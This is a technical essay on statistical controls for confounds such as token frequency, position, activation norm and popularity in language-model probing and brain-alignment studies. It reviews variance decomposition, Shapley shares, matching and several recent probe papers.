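Song and Zhong report the size of the positional part relative to the activations as a whole. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the average across layers is 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for Llama 2. It would be easy to read these figures as 84% and 14% of the variance, but they are ratios of largest singular values:

relative norm = ‖P‖ / ‖M‖

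M contains all the activations after subtracting μ, P contains their positional parts, and the bars stand for the largest singular value, which measures spread only along the direction in which the vectors spread most. A share of variance adds up the squared spread in every direction. Suppose the activations have a variance of 9 along one direction, all due to position, and a variance of 1 along each of 91 other directions, none of it due to position. The relative norm is 1, but position accounts for only 9% of the variance.

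To convert one into the other, we need the stable rank of each matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them:

position's share of variance = (relative norm)² × stable rank of P / stable rank of M

In layer 6 of GPT-2, the relative norm is 0.981 and the stable rank of P is 1.88, so position's share of the variance is 1.81 divided by the stable rank of M. That share would be 90% if the stable rank of M were 2, and 9% if it were 20.

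The average also does not show the large differences between layers. In GPT-2, the relative norm stays above 0.97 up to layer 8 and then falls to 0.075 in the final layer. In Llama 2, the relative norm depends on the text, averaging 0.07 on Wikipedia articles and 0.21 on code.

Llama's low figure may not represent ordinary tokens well. Song and Zhong left out the first token, but full stops and newlines can also have massive activations. On OpenWebText, the positional part has a stable rank of 1.00 in most early layers, so it lies almost entirely along one direction. The relative norm also barely changes over many layers. Massive activations at a few later tokens would produce this pattern, because they would dominate the largest singular value of both matrices.

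### Grouping activations into cells

Averaging also works for combinations of factors. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences, each generated by a hidden task such as rolling a die with particular biases. They took the activations at one position and grouped them into cells by task and current token. They then computed the residual variance ratio,

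SS_within / SS_total

where SS_total is the mean squared distance of the activations from their overall average, and SS_within is their mean squared distance from the average of their own cell. A ratio of 0 means that task and token determine the activation completely. At the last position, the ratio was between 0.004 and 0.025 in every layer for the dice. For Markov chains, in which each token depends on the one before, it was between 0.005 and 0.071.

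The factors can interact even when the residual ratio is low. In the last layer of the Markov model, the ratio was 0.005, but 51% of the variance between cells came from the interaction of task and token. The effect of task on the activation in that layer depends on the token, so no single number describes the task's contribution.

A high ratio can mean that the cells leave out something the model tracks. Yan and colleagues also hid strings of balanced brackets among random tokens. When they defined cells by the hidden string and its last three brackets, the ratio rose to nearly 1 wherever the model had to match distant brackets. Grouping by the number of unclosed brackets left 58–84% of the variance unexplained, while grouping by the full sequence of brackets so far left about 3%.

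For natural text, *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) groups activations near the end of the network by the token that comes next. Variance within the groups makes up 79–91% of the total in every model except GPT-2 XL, where it is 69%. Every activation in a group has the same next token, so the frequency of that token can explain at most the variance between groups, which is 31% in GPT-2 XL and 9–21% in the other models. Shares of variance avoid a problem in an earlier version of the work, which used a measure that depends on the number of dimensions and found a spurious trend spanning two orders of magnitude.

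Each cell needs many activations. An activation alone in its cell equals the cell's average, so having many small cells pushes the residual ratio towards zero whatever the factors are. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* therefore uses only tokens that occur at least 50 times.

### Regression and the order of entry

Frequency and norm vary continuously, and no collection of texts contains every combination of them, so researchers usually use regression. The outcome they model is often a single number per token, such as the output of a probe, rather than the whole activation.

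Take the researcher who trained a probe for whether a model knows a person. Suppose she applies it to names in ordinary text, using activations from an early layer, and records its score for each name. She then predicts the score from the log frequency of the name's last token, the log of its position and the norm of its activation. She fits a regression for every combination of the three and gets these (invented) results on new data:

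| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.29 |
| Position | 0.12 |
| Norm | 0.20 |
| Frequency and position | 0.38 |
| Frequency and norm | 0.36 |
| Position and norm | 0.28 |
| All three | 0.43 |

The three individual R² values add up to 0.61, but the full regression explains only 0.43 of the variance, so the predictors overlap. Two regressions are nested if one contains all the predictors of the other, and the rise in R² from the smaller to the larger is the incremental R² of the added predictors. The incremental R² of norm is 0.20 if it enters first. If it enters last, it is 0.43 − 0.38 = 0.05, where 0.38 is the R² of frequency and position together. The first figure measures how well norm predicts the score on its own, and the second measures how much it adds to frequency and position.

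A predictor's unique variance is its incremental R² when it enters last. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) gives the formulas for two sets of predictors, A and B:

unique to A = R²(A and B) − R²(B)

unique to B = R²(A and B) − R²(A)

shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A and B)

The paper tests each quantity by shuffling the pairing of predictions and outcomes 1,000 times, in blocks that keep short stretches of time intact. However, it uses the squared correlation on new data as R², which hides some bad predictions because a correlation of −0.3 counts as 0.09 of the variance explained.

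In the example, the unique variance is 0.15 for frequency, 0.07 for position and 0.05 for norm. These add up to 0.27, which leaves 0.16 shared. Frequency and norm alone share most of that, 0.11. Position and norm share 0.02, frequency and position share 0.01, and all three share 0.02.

Shared variance can be negative, so it isn't really an amount of anything. Suppose two predictors have a correlation of 0.8, and the outcome has a correlation of 0.5 with the first and 0 with the second. Separately they explain 25% and 0% of the variance, but together they explain 69%, because the second predictor accounts for variation in the first that is unrelated to the outcome. Shared variance is the sum of the separate percentages minus the joint one, which here is −44%.

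The choice of measure affects how much variance is attributed to a category. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) predicts brain activity from SAE features of GPT-2 XL, sorted into categories such as semantic and syntactic. Semantic features alone account for 88% of the explained variance, but only 52% of the explained variance is unique to them. Lexical features are the second-largest category in early layers, but none of the explained variance in the layer tested is unique to them.

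### Shapley shares

Shapley shares avoid choosing an order by averaging over all of them. With three predictors there are six orders:

| Order of entry | Frequency adds | Position adds | Norm adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, position, norm | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Frequency, norm, position | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Position, frequency, norm | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Position, norm, frequency | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
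| Norm, frequency, position | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Norm, position, frequency | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 0.217 | 0.092 | 0.122 |

The averages always add up to the full R², here 0.43. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) gives the general formula for predictor i out of p:

share of i = Σ [s! (p − s − 1)! / p!] × [R²(S and i) − R²(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of predictors other than i, and s is the number of predictors in S. The method needs one regression for each of the 2^p subsets of the p predictors, so each new predictor doubles the number of regressions.

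The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. According to *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021), it gives the same result as a measure that Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed for regression in 1980. It splits shared variance equally among the predictors that share it. Norm therefore gets its unique 0.05, half of the 0.11 it shares with frequency, half of the 0.02 it shares with position and a third of the 0.02 that all three share, for a total of 0.122.

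In the brain study, the semantic features' Shapley share is 65%, between the 52% that is unique to them and the 88% they explain on their own.

An equal split is only a convention, and the resulting shares depend on which predictors the researcher includes. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) considers an outcome that depends on one variable, with perfect copies of that variable among the predictors. As the number of copies grows, the real cause's share approaches zero. Suppose the researcher in the example adds a second frequency measure, from another corpus, that matches the first exactly. The full R² stays at 0.43, but the original frequency measure's share falls from 0.217 to 0.120, and norm's share falls from 0.122 to 0.102 even though norm has not changed.

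The same paper also questions why regressions that nobody would use should count towards a variable's importance. This objection is a good one here because a token's frequency and position are fixed before the model runs, while its norm is computed by the model. In half of the orders, norm enters the regression before frequency and so gets credit for variance that frequency may have caused.

### What the proposed concept adds

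The regression on frequency, position and norm does not test the researcher's claim that the probe detects whether the model knows a person. She therefore adds the person's fame, a rough measure of whether the model knows them, as a fourth predictor. R² rises from 0.43 to 0.46, so fame explains a further 3% of the total variance, or about 5% of the variance the other three predictors left unexplained.

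Fame accounts for at least 3% of the variance in the probe's score, provided the regression is otherwise sound, and may account for more. If fame alone had an R² of 0.20, 0.17 of that would overlap with the other predictors, and the regression can't determine how much of the overlap is due to fame. The 3% is fame's share if the whole overlap belongs to the other predictors.

The increment can also be large. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) predicts how confident a Gemma model claims to be in its answers. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens explains 8.4% of the variance in stated confidence. Activations from a single position at the best layer added 0.38 to the R² obtained from six summaries of these log-probabilities together, including the lowest, the highest and the variance. This is good evidence that stated confidence doesn't simply follow token probabilities.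 But none of the six summaries measures token frequency, position or norm, so some of the 0.38 could come from those.

### Matching instead of regression

Matching famous and obscure names on token frequency doesn't require the researcher to assume anything about how frequency affects the score. A regression does, and its correction for frequency is only as accurate as the curve it fits.

Matching names on frequency, position and norm loses data. If a researcher comparing 2,000 famous and obscure names divides each variable into ten bins, there are 1,000 combinations, with an average of two names in each. Many combinations will contain only famous names or only obscure ones, and she has to discard those. Her result then applies only to the remaining names, which probably don't include those of the most famous people. Regression keeps every name, but it extrapolates where famous and obscure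 names don't overlap on these variables.

Reweighting keeps every example but changes how much each counts. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) found that a model needs more dimensions of its activations to predict rarer tokens, with a correlation of 0.49 between rarity and the number of dimensions. Common tokens dominate the measure behind this result, which might have made rare tokens seem to need more dimensions than they do. Weighting each activation by the inverse frequency of its next token lowered the correlation only to 0.43.

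Neither matching nor regression controls for variables the researcher hasn't measured. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* draws all the tokens in a prompt from the same frequency band, but warns that frequency varies with other token properties, such as length in characters.

### Common errors

A regression can fail to remove a confound because its fit is too simple. Suppose a probe's score is high for very rare and very common tokens, and low for those in between. A straight line through these scores is nearly flat, so controlling for frequency changes almost nothing. If the proposed concept is also more common at both extremes, the regression attributes the effect of frequency to the concept. Using frequency bins or a flexible curve solves this problem. For position, a separate indicator for the first token is a sensible minimum, because massive activations often make that token very different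 from the rest.

Another error is to compute R² on the same data used to fit the regression. There, R² never falls when a predictor is added, even if the predictor is pure noise. For k noise predictors and n examples, its expected value is

k / (n − 1)

If a researcher uses all 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations to predict random numbers for 2,000 names, she should expect an R² of about 0.38 on the data used for fitting, and around zero or below on new data. This matters most when she compares a few simple confounds with a whole activation, because a regression on the activation has far more coefficients that can fit noise.

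Over-control (controlling for a mediator) is harder to detect because the statistics can all be calculated correctly. If the model recognises famous people partly by a trace of token frequency, controlling for frequency removes that part of fame's effect, and the 0.03 understates fame's contribution.

Controlling for activation norm can remove part of the signal under study, because the norm is computed from the activation and can change with that signal. Suppose recognising a person adds a vector of length 5 to an activation of length 10, at right angles to it. The norm rises to about 11.2, so controlling for norm removes some of the recognition signal.

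Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, show that a model can depend on the positional part. They estimated it with the same kind of averaging as Song and Zhong, then removed it inside the attention blocks of two versions of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. In a version with no explicit position encoding, removing it from the first four tokens raised perplexity from 7.56 to over 1,000. When they kept only the positional part of those tokens, perplexity rose to just 8.20.

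In the version with rotary embeddings, completely removing the first four tokens' average activations raised perplexity from 6.06 to 12.28. But removing only the positional part, which Song and Zhong define as the difference between those averages and the average over all positions, raised it to over 1,000. Subtracting the positional part before an analysis may therefore discard part of the mechanism, at least for the first few tokens.

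### Simple features behind brain scores

Neuroscientists have used nested regressions to test whether language models process language as the brain does. They predict a person's brain activity from a model's activations for the same text and call the accuracy a "brain score". In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT2-XL predicted all the explainable variance in one dataset. Untrained models also scored surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer's design is itself brain-like.

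Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same data, in which people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time. To find out how much of GPT2-XL's score a set of simple features could account for, they computed

Ω = 1 − [R²(simple features and model) − R²(simple features)] / R²(model)

Ω is the share of a model's explained variance that is not unique to that model. In the invented example, with norm as the model and frequency and position as the simple features, Ω is 1 − 0.05/0.20, or 75%.

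For the untrained GPT2-XL, sentence length and position in the passage accounted for 98.4% of the explained variance in one experiment and 100% in the other. According to the paper, the network encodes length because a nonlinearity in the first layer gives every token's vector a slightly positive average, so the sum over a sentence reflects its length. It encodes position because the position embeddings, though random, are the same for every passage, so sentences in the same place get similar vectors.

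For the trained model, Feghhi and colleagues added more complex features step by step:

| Simple features | Ω, experiment 1 (%) | Ω, experiment 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1 | 60.7 |
| Adding word embeddings that ignore context | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| Adding word senses | 86.2 | 92.5 |
| Adding sentence structure | 89.9 | 97.8 |

These percentages are high partly because Ω assigns the whole overlap to the simple features. They show that GPT2-XL explains little beyond the simple features, but not that the brain responds to those features rather than to something that varies with them. GPT2-XL's R² is also very low, at about 0.03.

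Testing on held-out data can mislead if those data are too similar to the training data. Earlier studies had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage often appeared in both. Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that has no information about language and treats neighbouring sentences in a passage as similar. With random assignment, it predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. Keeping each passage entirely in one set reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers, with correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 between the scores from the two ways of splitting the data. Activations from the same text are also related, so probe studies should keep each text in one set too.

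*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) later tested more models on the three datasets that both earlier studies used. Position and word rate accounted for over 98% of the variance that untrained GPT2-XL explained in each dataset. Simple features accounted for over 80% of the variance that the trained model explained, although reaching that level in one dataset also required word embeddings that ignore context.

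Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they may be over-controlling. In one dataset, activity at many electrodes rises over the course of a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning. Position predicts this rise, but so would any good measure of how much meaning the reader has built up. The result for untrained models doesn't have this problem, because an untrained model hasn't learned any meaning that position could stand in for.

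### Position in an EEG decoder

*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026) applies the same logic to a decoder, but measures accuracy instead of R². One participant read about 240,000 words of fiction, one word at a time, while 19 scalp electrodes recorded brain activity. The decoder used the recordings to predict a language model's activation for each word. Marquardt and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the true word ranked among the ten best matches in a pool of 512 words from the same session. They then subtracted the accuracy they got after shuffling the predictions, which removes the advantage of guessing common words.

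In its most complex form, the decoder included a transformer with position embeddings, and its targets were activations from layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, which reflect the preceding text. These targets drift over a session, so the decoder could gain accuracy just by knowing how far into the session a word came. To measure this, Marquardt and colleagues ran the trained decoder with three nested sets of information:

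| Information available to the decoder | Gain over shuffled predictions (points) | Increment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Position and EEG for the preceding words | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Position and EEG for all words so far, including the current one | 7.8 | 3.1 |

About a third of the apparent decoding therefore needed no brain activity. As expected, position alone gave no improvement when the targets were the language model's input embeddings, which don't depend on context.

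The order of entry matters here as well, because the current word's EEG enters last and the 3.1 points include only what it adds to everything else. A decoder without the transformer, and therefore without any information about position, gained 5.5 points from the current word's EEG alone. The comparison is rough because the two decoders differ in design, but it suggests that the 3.1 points understate how much information the current word's EEG contains.

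The gains are probably too high, because Marquardt and colleagues used the same data to choose when to stop training and to measure accuracy. Position alone accounts for little of the increase in gains from adding more data. With ten times as much training data, the gain from position alone rose from 2.4 to 3.7 points, while the rest of the gain rose from 3.8 to 11.3 points.

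## Whether probe results survive when the confounds are controlled

Frequency is especially likely to confound probes for what a model knows or remembers, because models learn facts from the text they are trained on. A probe that seems to detect knowledge of a fact may only detect the model's exposure to it in training. Some of these probes remain accurate under controls, but others lose much of their apparent accuracy.

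### Training order

The finding that probes can detect when a model learned something mostly survives these controls. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random three-token string, such as "sjdhf". They split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, with five passes through each group's data. They then asked about each string in a form not seen during fine-tuning, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and trained linear probes on the activations to predict the string's group.

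This design controls for token frequency and position, two of the three usual confounds, before any statistical analysis. The strings are random, so the model learns nothing about them in pretraining, and token frequencies differ between groups only by chance. All the strings have the same number of tokens, so each word of the question has the same position in every example. The groups also get the same amount of training, so no group is more familiar just because the model saw it more often.

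A probe distinguished the first group from the last with more than 90% accuracy on strings left out of its training. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart, especially early ones. Accuracy fell to chance (50%) when the labels were shuffled, when the model had no fine-tuning, and when the model was fine-tuned on all the groups mixed together from the start.

The design does not control for norm. In a model fine-tuned in two stages instead of six, activation norms at the last token were about 4.5% larger for the later group. If the norms are roughly normally distributed, a cutoff on norm alone would classify about 62% of the strings correctly. But at the third token from the end, the two groups had the same average norm, and a probe there still reached about 70% accuracy.

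In a more thorough test on the two-stage model, Krasheninnikov and colleagues matched the groups on six statistics of each activation: its norm, its largest entry, and the mean, standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided the entries are) and kurtosis (how extreme their outliers are) of its entries. They divided each statistic into bins, forming a six-dimensional grid, and discarded examples until each cell held equal numbers from both groups. Matching the statistics jointly also keeps a probe from exploiting combinations, such as a high norm with high kurtosis, that could differ between the groups even if each statistic matched separately.

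Matching training examples on activation norm and five other statistics means discarding some of them, which by itself lowers a probe's accuracy. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore compared the matched probe with one trained on an equally small set chosen at random. The matched probe did noticeably worse at only two, or perhaps three, of the last ten token positions, so the six statistics contribute to the result at some positions but don't explain it.

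The matching is necessarily rough because 15 bins per statistic give over 11 million cells for about 12,800 strings. Narrow bins leave few usable examples, while wide bins leave differences within each cell. The team tried between 5 and 75 bins. They matched only the probe's training data, so differences in norm could still have helped the probe slightly on the test data.

Confidence is another possible explanation, since a model may be surer about what it learned last. Matching on seven logit statistics, including entropy, had a larger effect than before at the same two positions. The team also sampled 20 continuations from each position and matched on how uncertain and varied they were. This lowered the probes' scores by several percentage points at most positions, but most of the signal remained.

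### What the training-order probe detects

Even with norm ruled out, the direction may encode something other than time. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on one of the earlier groups, as a seventh stage, that group's average activation moved to the "most recent" end, which fits recency better than date of first exposure. But training on a group for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved its average activation further in the "recent" direction. This doesn't affect the main result, because the groups there received equal amounts of training. In an ordinary model, where exposure varies enormously, the same probe could easily label something as recent because the model saw it often.

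The probe still distinguished the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy after 30 further passes through all six groups mixed together. No group was then more recent than any other, which makes simple recency a less likely explanation. The authors suggest that training doesn't remove the distinction because it does no harm. They also found that the direction separating seen from unseen strings puts the groups in their training order, so the probe may be detecting degrees of familiarity. A model fine-tuned to report the training stage was right about 80% of the time on new strings, but this doesn't show that it uses the information without such fine-tuning.

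Recency is harder to isolate in pretraining, because developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) inserted documents at known points in the training of OLMo 2, a model with public training data. By the end of training, the earliest documents had kept only 21% of their peak effect, compared with 82% for the latest. Early and late documents were still about equally detectable at that point, which hid the forgetting. The late documents must have had a smaller effect to begin with, probably because the learning rate was low by then. Krasheninnikov and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, so their result doesn't have this problem.

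### Shortcuts in the question

Probes that predict hallucination lose more accuracy when researchers add controls. These probes use a model's activations after a question, before it starts to answer, to predict whether the answer will be correct. They might be accurate because the activations encode whether the model can answer that particular question, or only because the activations encode the kind of question and some kinds are easier than others.

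*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several ways a probe can predict hallucination from the question alone. Llama-3-8B gets 73% of the yes-or-no questions in one dataset right, but only 40% of those with a numerical answer, so recognising the type of question helps a probe predict whether the model will be right. Faulty answer keys create another shortcut. In the ParaRel dataset, the only accepted answer to a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he was also a mathematician. If the key wrongly rejects many answers about fields of work, a probe can learn to predict failure for any question on that topic.

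To measure all such shortcuts together, Seo and colleagues gave the questions to a separate text encoder with 22.7 million parameters. They trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama's answer would be correct. The encoder has no access to Llama and is too small to know many facts, so they attribute its success to the question. On ParaRel, it reached an AUROC of 82.6 out of 100. A probe on Llama's own activations reached 88.8. The contribution of Llama's knowledge about itself is then

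AUROC(activations) − AUROC(question encoder) = 88.76 − 82.61 = 6.15

The encoder thus achieves 84% of the probe's improvement over chance. Seo and colleagues then tested both classifiers on subjects that were missing from their training data:

| Questions | Question encoder | Activation probe | Difference | Encoder's share of the gain over chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 82.6 | 88.8 | 6.2 | 84 |
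| ParaRel, new subjects | 57.6 | 70.3 | 12.8 | 37 |
| Mintaka, without yes-or-no and numerical questions | 64.1 | 75.7 | 11.6 | 55 |
| The same, new subjects | 61.6 | 72.8 | 11.2 | 51 |
| Explain (long answers) | 69.4 | 84.7 | 15.3 | 56 |
| Explain, new subjects | 61.9 | 68.6 | 6.7 | 64 |

The probe's score falls on new subjects in all three datasets, most on ParaRel and Explain, so part of the score came from recognising the subject. Seo and colleagues also conclude that probes use more of the model's self-knowledge when shortcuts are weaker, but only the ParaRel results support this. The difference hardly changes on Mintaka and falls by more than half on Explain.

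A simpler signal outscored the probe on ParaRel's new subjects, 73.1 to 70.3, although it had scored only 69.2 on the original test. Seo and colleagues prompted Llama to answer in one word and used the average probability of its top candidates for the first token as the signal. A single number can carry little information about a question's subject, which probably explains why changing the subjects didn't lower the score.

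### What the subtraction assumes

The subtraction is valid only if the two sources of information make additive contributions to the score, and in AUROC they don't, because a useless predictor scores 50 rather than 0 and improvements get harder as the score approaches 100. On ParaRel, the probe closes 35% of the gap between the encoder and a perfect score, and 30% on new subjects, so by this measure its advantage didn't grow.

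Seo and colleagues derive their measure from Shapley analysis, but they calculate only the order in which the question enters first and gets credit for all of its overlap with self-knowledge. The opposite order would require a score for self-knowledge alone, and no one can separate self-knowledge from the rest of an activation.

The encoder is also an imperfect stand-in for how Llama represents the question. Llama is several hundred times larger and may represent the question in more detail, and the subtraction would count that extra detail as self-knowledge. An error in the other direction is just as plausible. If the encoder can tell from a name that a person is famous, it can predict that Llama knows about them, and the subtraction removes some of the self-knowledge it was supposed to isolate. The 6.15 could therefore be too high or too low.

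Using another large language model instead of a small encoder avoids the first error. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict one model's correctness from the activations of another of similar size. On full test sets, these usually did about as well as probes on the model's own activations. This result doesn't rule out self-knowledge, because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A signal of whether the second model is right therefore also predicts well whether the first one is.

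Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on those where the two models differed. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5%, which was statistically significant for all nine combinations of model and dataset. In mathematics there was still no advantage.

This test puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because any sign that the other model knows the answer leads to the wrong prediction on these questions. Even if that explains the result, models would still have signals about their own success, so the conclusion holds. A harder problem is that the three models learned from different text, so if each model carries a trace of how often it saw a name, that trace is also specific to the model. The test therefore rules out shortcuts in the question but doesn't control for how often each model saw a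 name in training.

### Controls built into the task

In some tasks, the text contains almost nothing a probe could exploit. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small Qwen model 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each followed from a set of premises. Half were invalid, each because of a single edit. The model answered "yes" every time, but a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96 on argument structures absent from the probe's training data. A measure of word overlap reached 0.76 and a separate text encoder reached 0.64.

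The set also included 73 invalid conclusions made from the same words as a valid one, apart from a few changes of grammatical form. The probe still scored 0.90 on these. Token frequencies are nearly identical within each pair, so they can't explain the result. The probe did little better than chance in the first few layers and didn't reach 0.95 until layer 16, so the signal is unlikely to come directly from the embeddings.

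In the more usual setting, where a model writes an answer freely and the probe judges it, Villuri and colleagues found that ten simple features of the answer's text matched or beat the probes. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) also suggests that such detectors rely on dataset-specific cues. A detector with settings chosen on one dataset did no better than chance on another.

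### Popularity and recall

The most obvious cue for a probe that predicts whether a model knows something is the popularity of the subject it is asked about. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. For example, a model may wrongly say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it recalls his real association with the city. If asked where an obscure person was born, it may name a plausible city without recalling anything about that person.

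To separate these two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the later tokens to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an incorrect answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Of Llama-3-8B's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated hallucinations and 7,381 were unassociated hallucinations.

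They then sorted the subjects into three bins by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least popular bin, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated ones. In the most popular bin, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Norm also varied with popularity. In the middle layers, the activations of subjects' names had norms about 5% smaller for unassociated hallucinations than for correct answers, and nearly the same for associated hallucinations as for correct answers.

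The next table shows how well different signals separate each kind of hallucination from correct answers in Llama-3-8B, as an AUROC:

| Signal | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity alone | 0.87 | 0.48 |

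For unassociated hallucinations, the best probe scores 0.93, but page views do nearly as well without using the model's internals. The probe's score alone is therefore little evidence that it detects anything other than popularity. For associated hallucinations, popularity is useless and the probe falls to 0.69. That is too low to be of much practical use, but it is better evidence of a signal for truth than the 0.93, because popularity can't explain it.

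The contrast depends partly on the labels. Cheang and colleagues label a hallucination as associated when it depends strongly on the subject's name, and models depend more on a name when they know something about the subject. This tends to pick out popular subjects, which would make popularity a poor way to tell these errors from correct answers. The threshold is the average dependence among correct answers, so many correct answers must fall below it, and the comparison includes some that depend little on the name. The conclusion that activations mostly reflect recall is reasonable, but the gap between 0.93 and 0.69 would probably be different with another threshold.

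### Frequency thresholds for linear representations

Frequency can also decide whether a linear probe has anything to find. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they approximated everything the model does between the subject's activation s in a middle layer and the final activation o by one linear map:

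o ≈ Ws + b

They estimated W and b from eight examples. They tested the map by using it to edit a subject's activation and checking whether the model's answer changed as intended, for instance from Miles Davis playing the trumpet to him playing the guitar. The relation's causality score is the share of edits that succeed.

Merullo and colleagues also counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training text. Across relations, the average count had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality score, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. The score was consistently above 0.9 once the average count passed about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (which has 6 billion parameters), and 4,000 for OLMo-1B.

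The same test on the OLMo models covered eight points in training, between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. Relations that were common enough already had a good linear map at the earliest point, so general progress in training isn't a sufficient explanation. However, no one varied the counts experimentally, and common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways. The thresholds are also rough because they come from only three models.

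A model can recall rare facts. Stars and their constellations appear together about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B names a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when it sees a few examples first. The causality score for this relation is only 44%, so the model evidently recalls these facts in some way that one linear map doesn't capture. If a linear probe for knowledge fails on rare facts, the reason may be how the model stores them.

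Merullo and colleagues also trained a regression to predict how often a term appears in the training text from how well the linear map works for it. For objects, the prediction was within a factor of ten about 70% of the time on held-out relations. A regression fitted to OLMo and applied to GPT-J was that close 65% of the time, compared with 42% when using only the model's answer probabilities and accuracy. Individual predictions can be far off, though. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times, but the regression estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

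### Familiarity with names

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (July 2026), Brzezinka tested a probe similar to the one for whether a model knows a person. The dataset has 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names. The invented names have about as many tokens as the real ones, so the position of the last token is little help in telling them apart. The probes learned to separate the most popular names from the invented ones.

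Brzezinka's probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC between 0.859 and 0.934 for the largest model in each of four families. The best classifier that used only the names' spelling reached 0.786, so spelling accounts for much but not all of the result. Brzezinka didn't match the names on the frequency of their parts, so the spelling classifier is the only check on token frequency.

A probe can separate real from invented names even if the model doesn't represent how well known the names are. Among real names, the rank correlation between the probe's score and page views was between 0.28 and 0.57 in models trained heavily on Polish text, but at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models. Two comparisons between a model and a further-trained version of it come close to an experiment, because the names, their spelling and their page views stay the same. The correlation rose from 0.102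 in Mistral-NeMo-12B to 0.277 in PLLuM-12B, a version with further training on Polish, and from 0.193 to 0.359 in a similar pair based on Llama-3.1-8B. The increase must come from the further training, most likely because it included more text about the people and places in question.

Bielik-11B, a Polish model, also answers correctly more often about popular names, from 6% of the time for the least popular to 68% for the most popular. Brzezinka found that the familiarity score still predicts errors after controlling for page views and the type of name (p = 0.013 for Bielik-11B and p < 0.001 for Qwen3-14B). These p-values show that familiarity adds predictive information, but they don't measure how much. The Qwen result also depends on very few successes, since the model answered mostly correctly for only 7 of 240 names.

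Gemma-4-12B was the only model that refused to answer when it didn't recognise a name. Adding or subtracting the familiarity direction in one layer's activations could raise its refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100% and lower the rate for obscure and invented ones from 73% to zero. Random directions of the same size never produced refusals and ruined the text. Gemma's refusals can therefore depend on the familiarity direction. But Brzezinka built this direction by comparing famous names with obscure and invented ones, so it may reflect how popular a name is as well as whether the model knows it.

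### Popularity as a cause of knowledge

Controlling for popularity may remove what these probes are supposed to detect, because popularity is a main reason models know things. According to the literature summarised in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), models answer factual questions more accurately when the training data contains more relevant documents, and their memory is more reliable for popular subjects. Comparing only equally popular people could therefore over-control by discarding most of the differences in knowledge.

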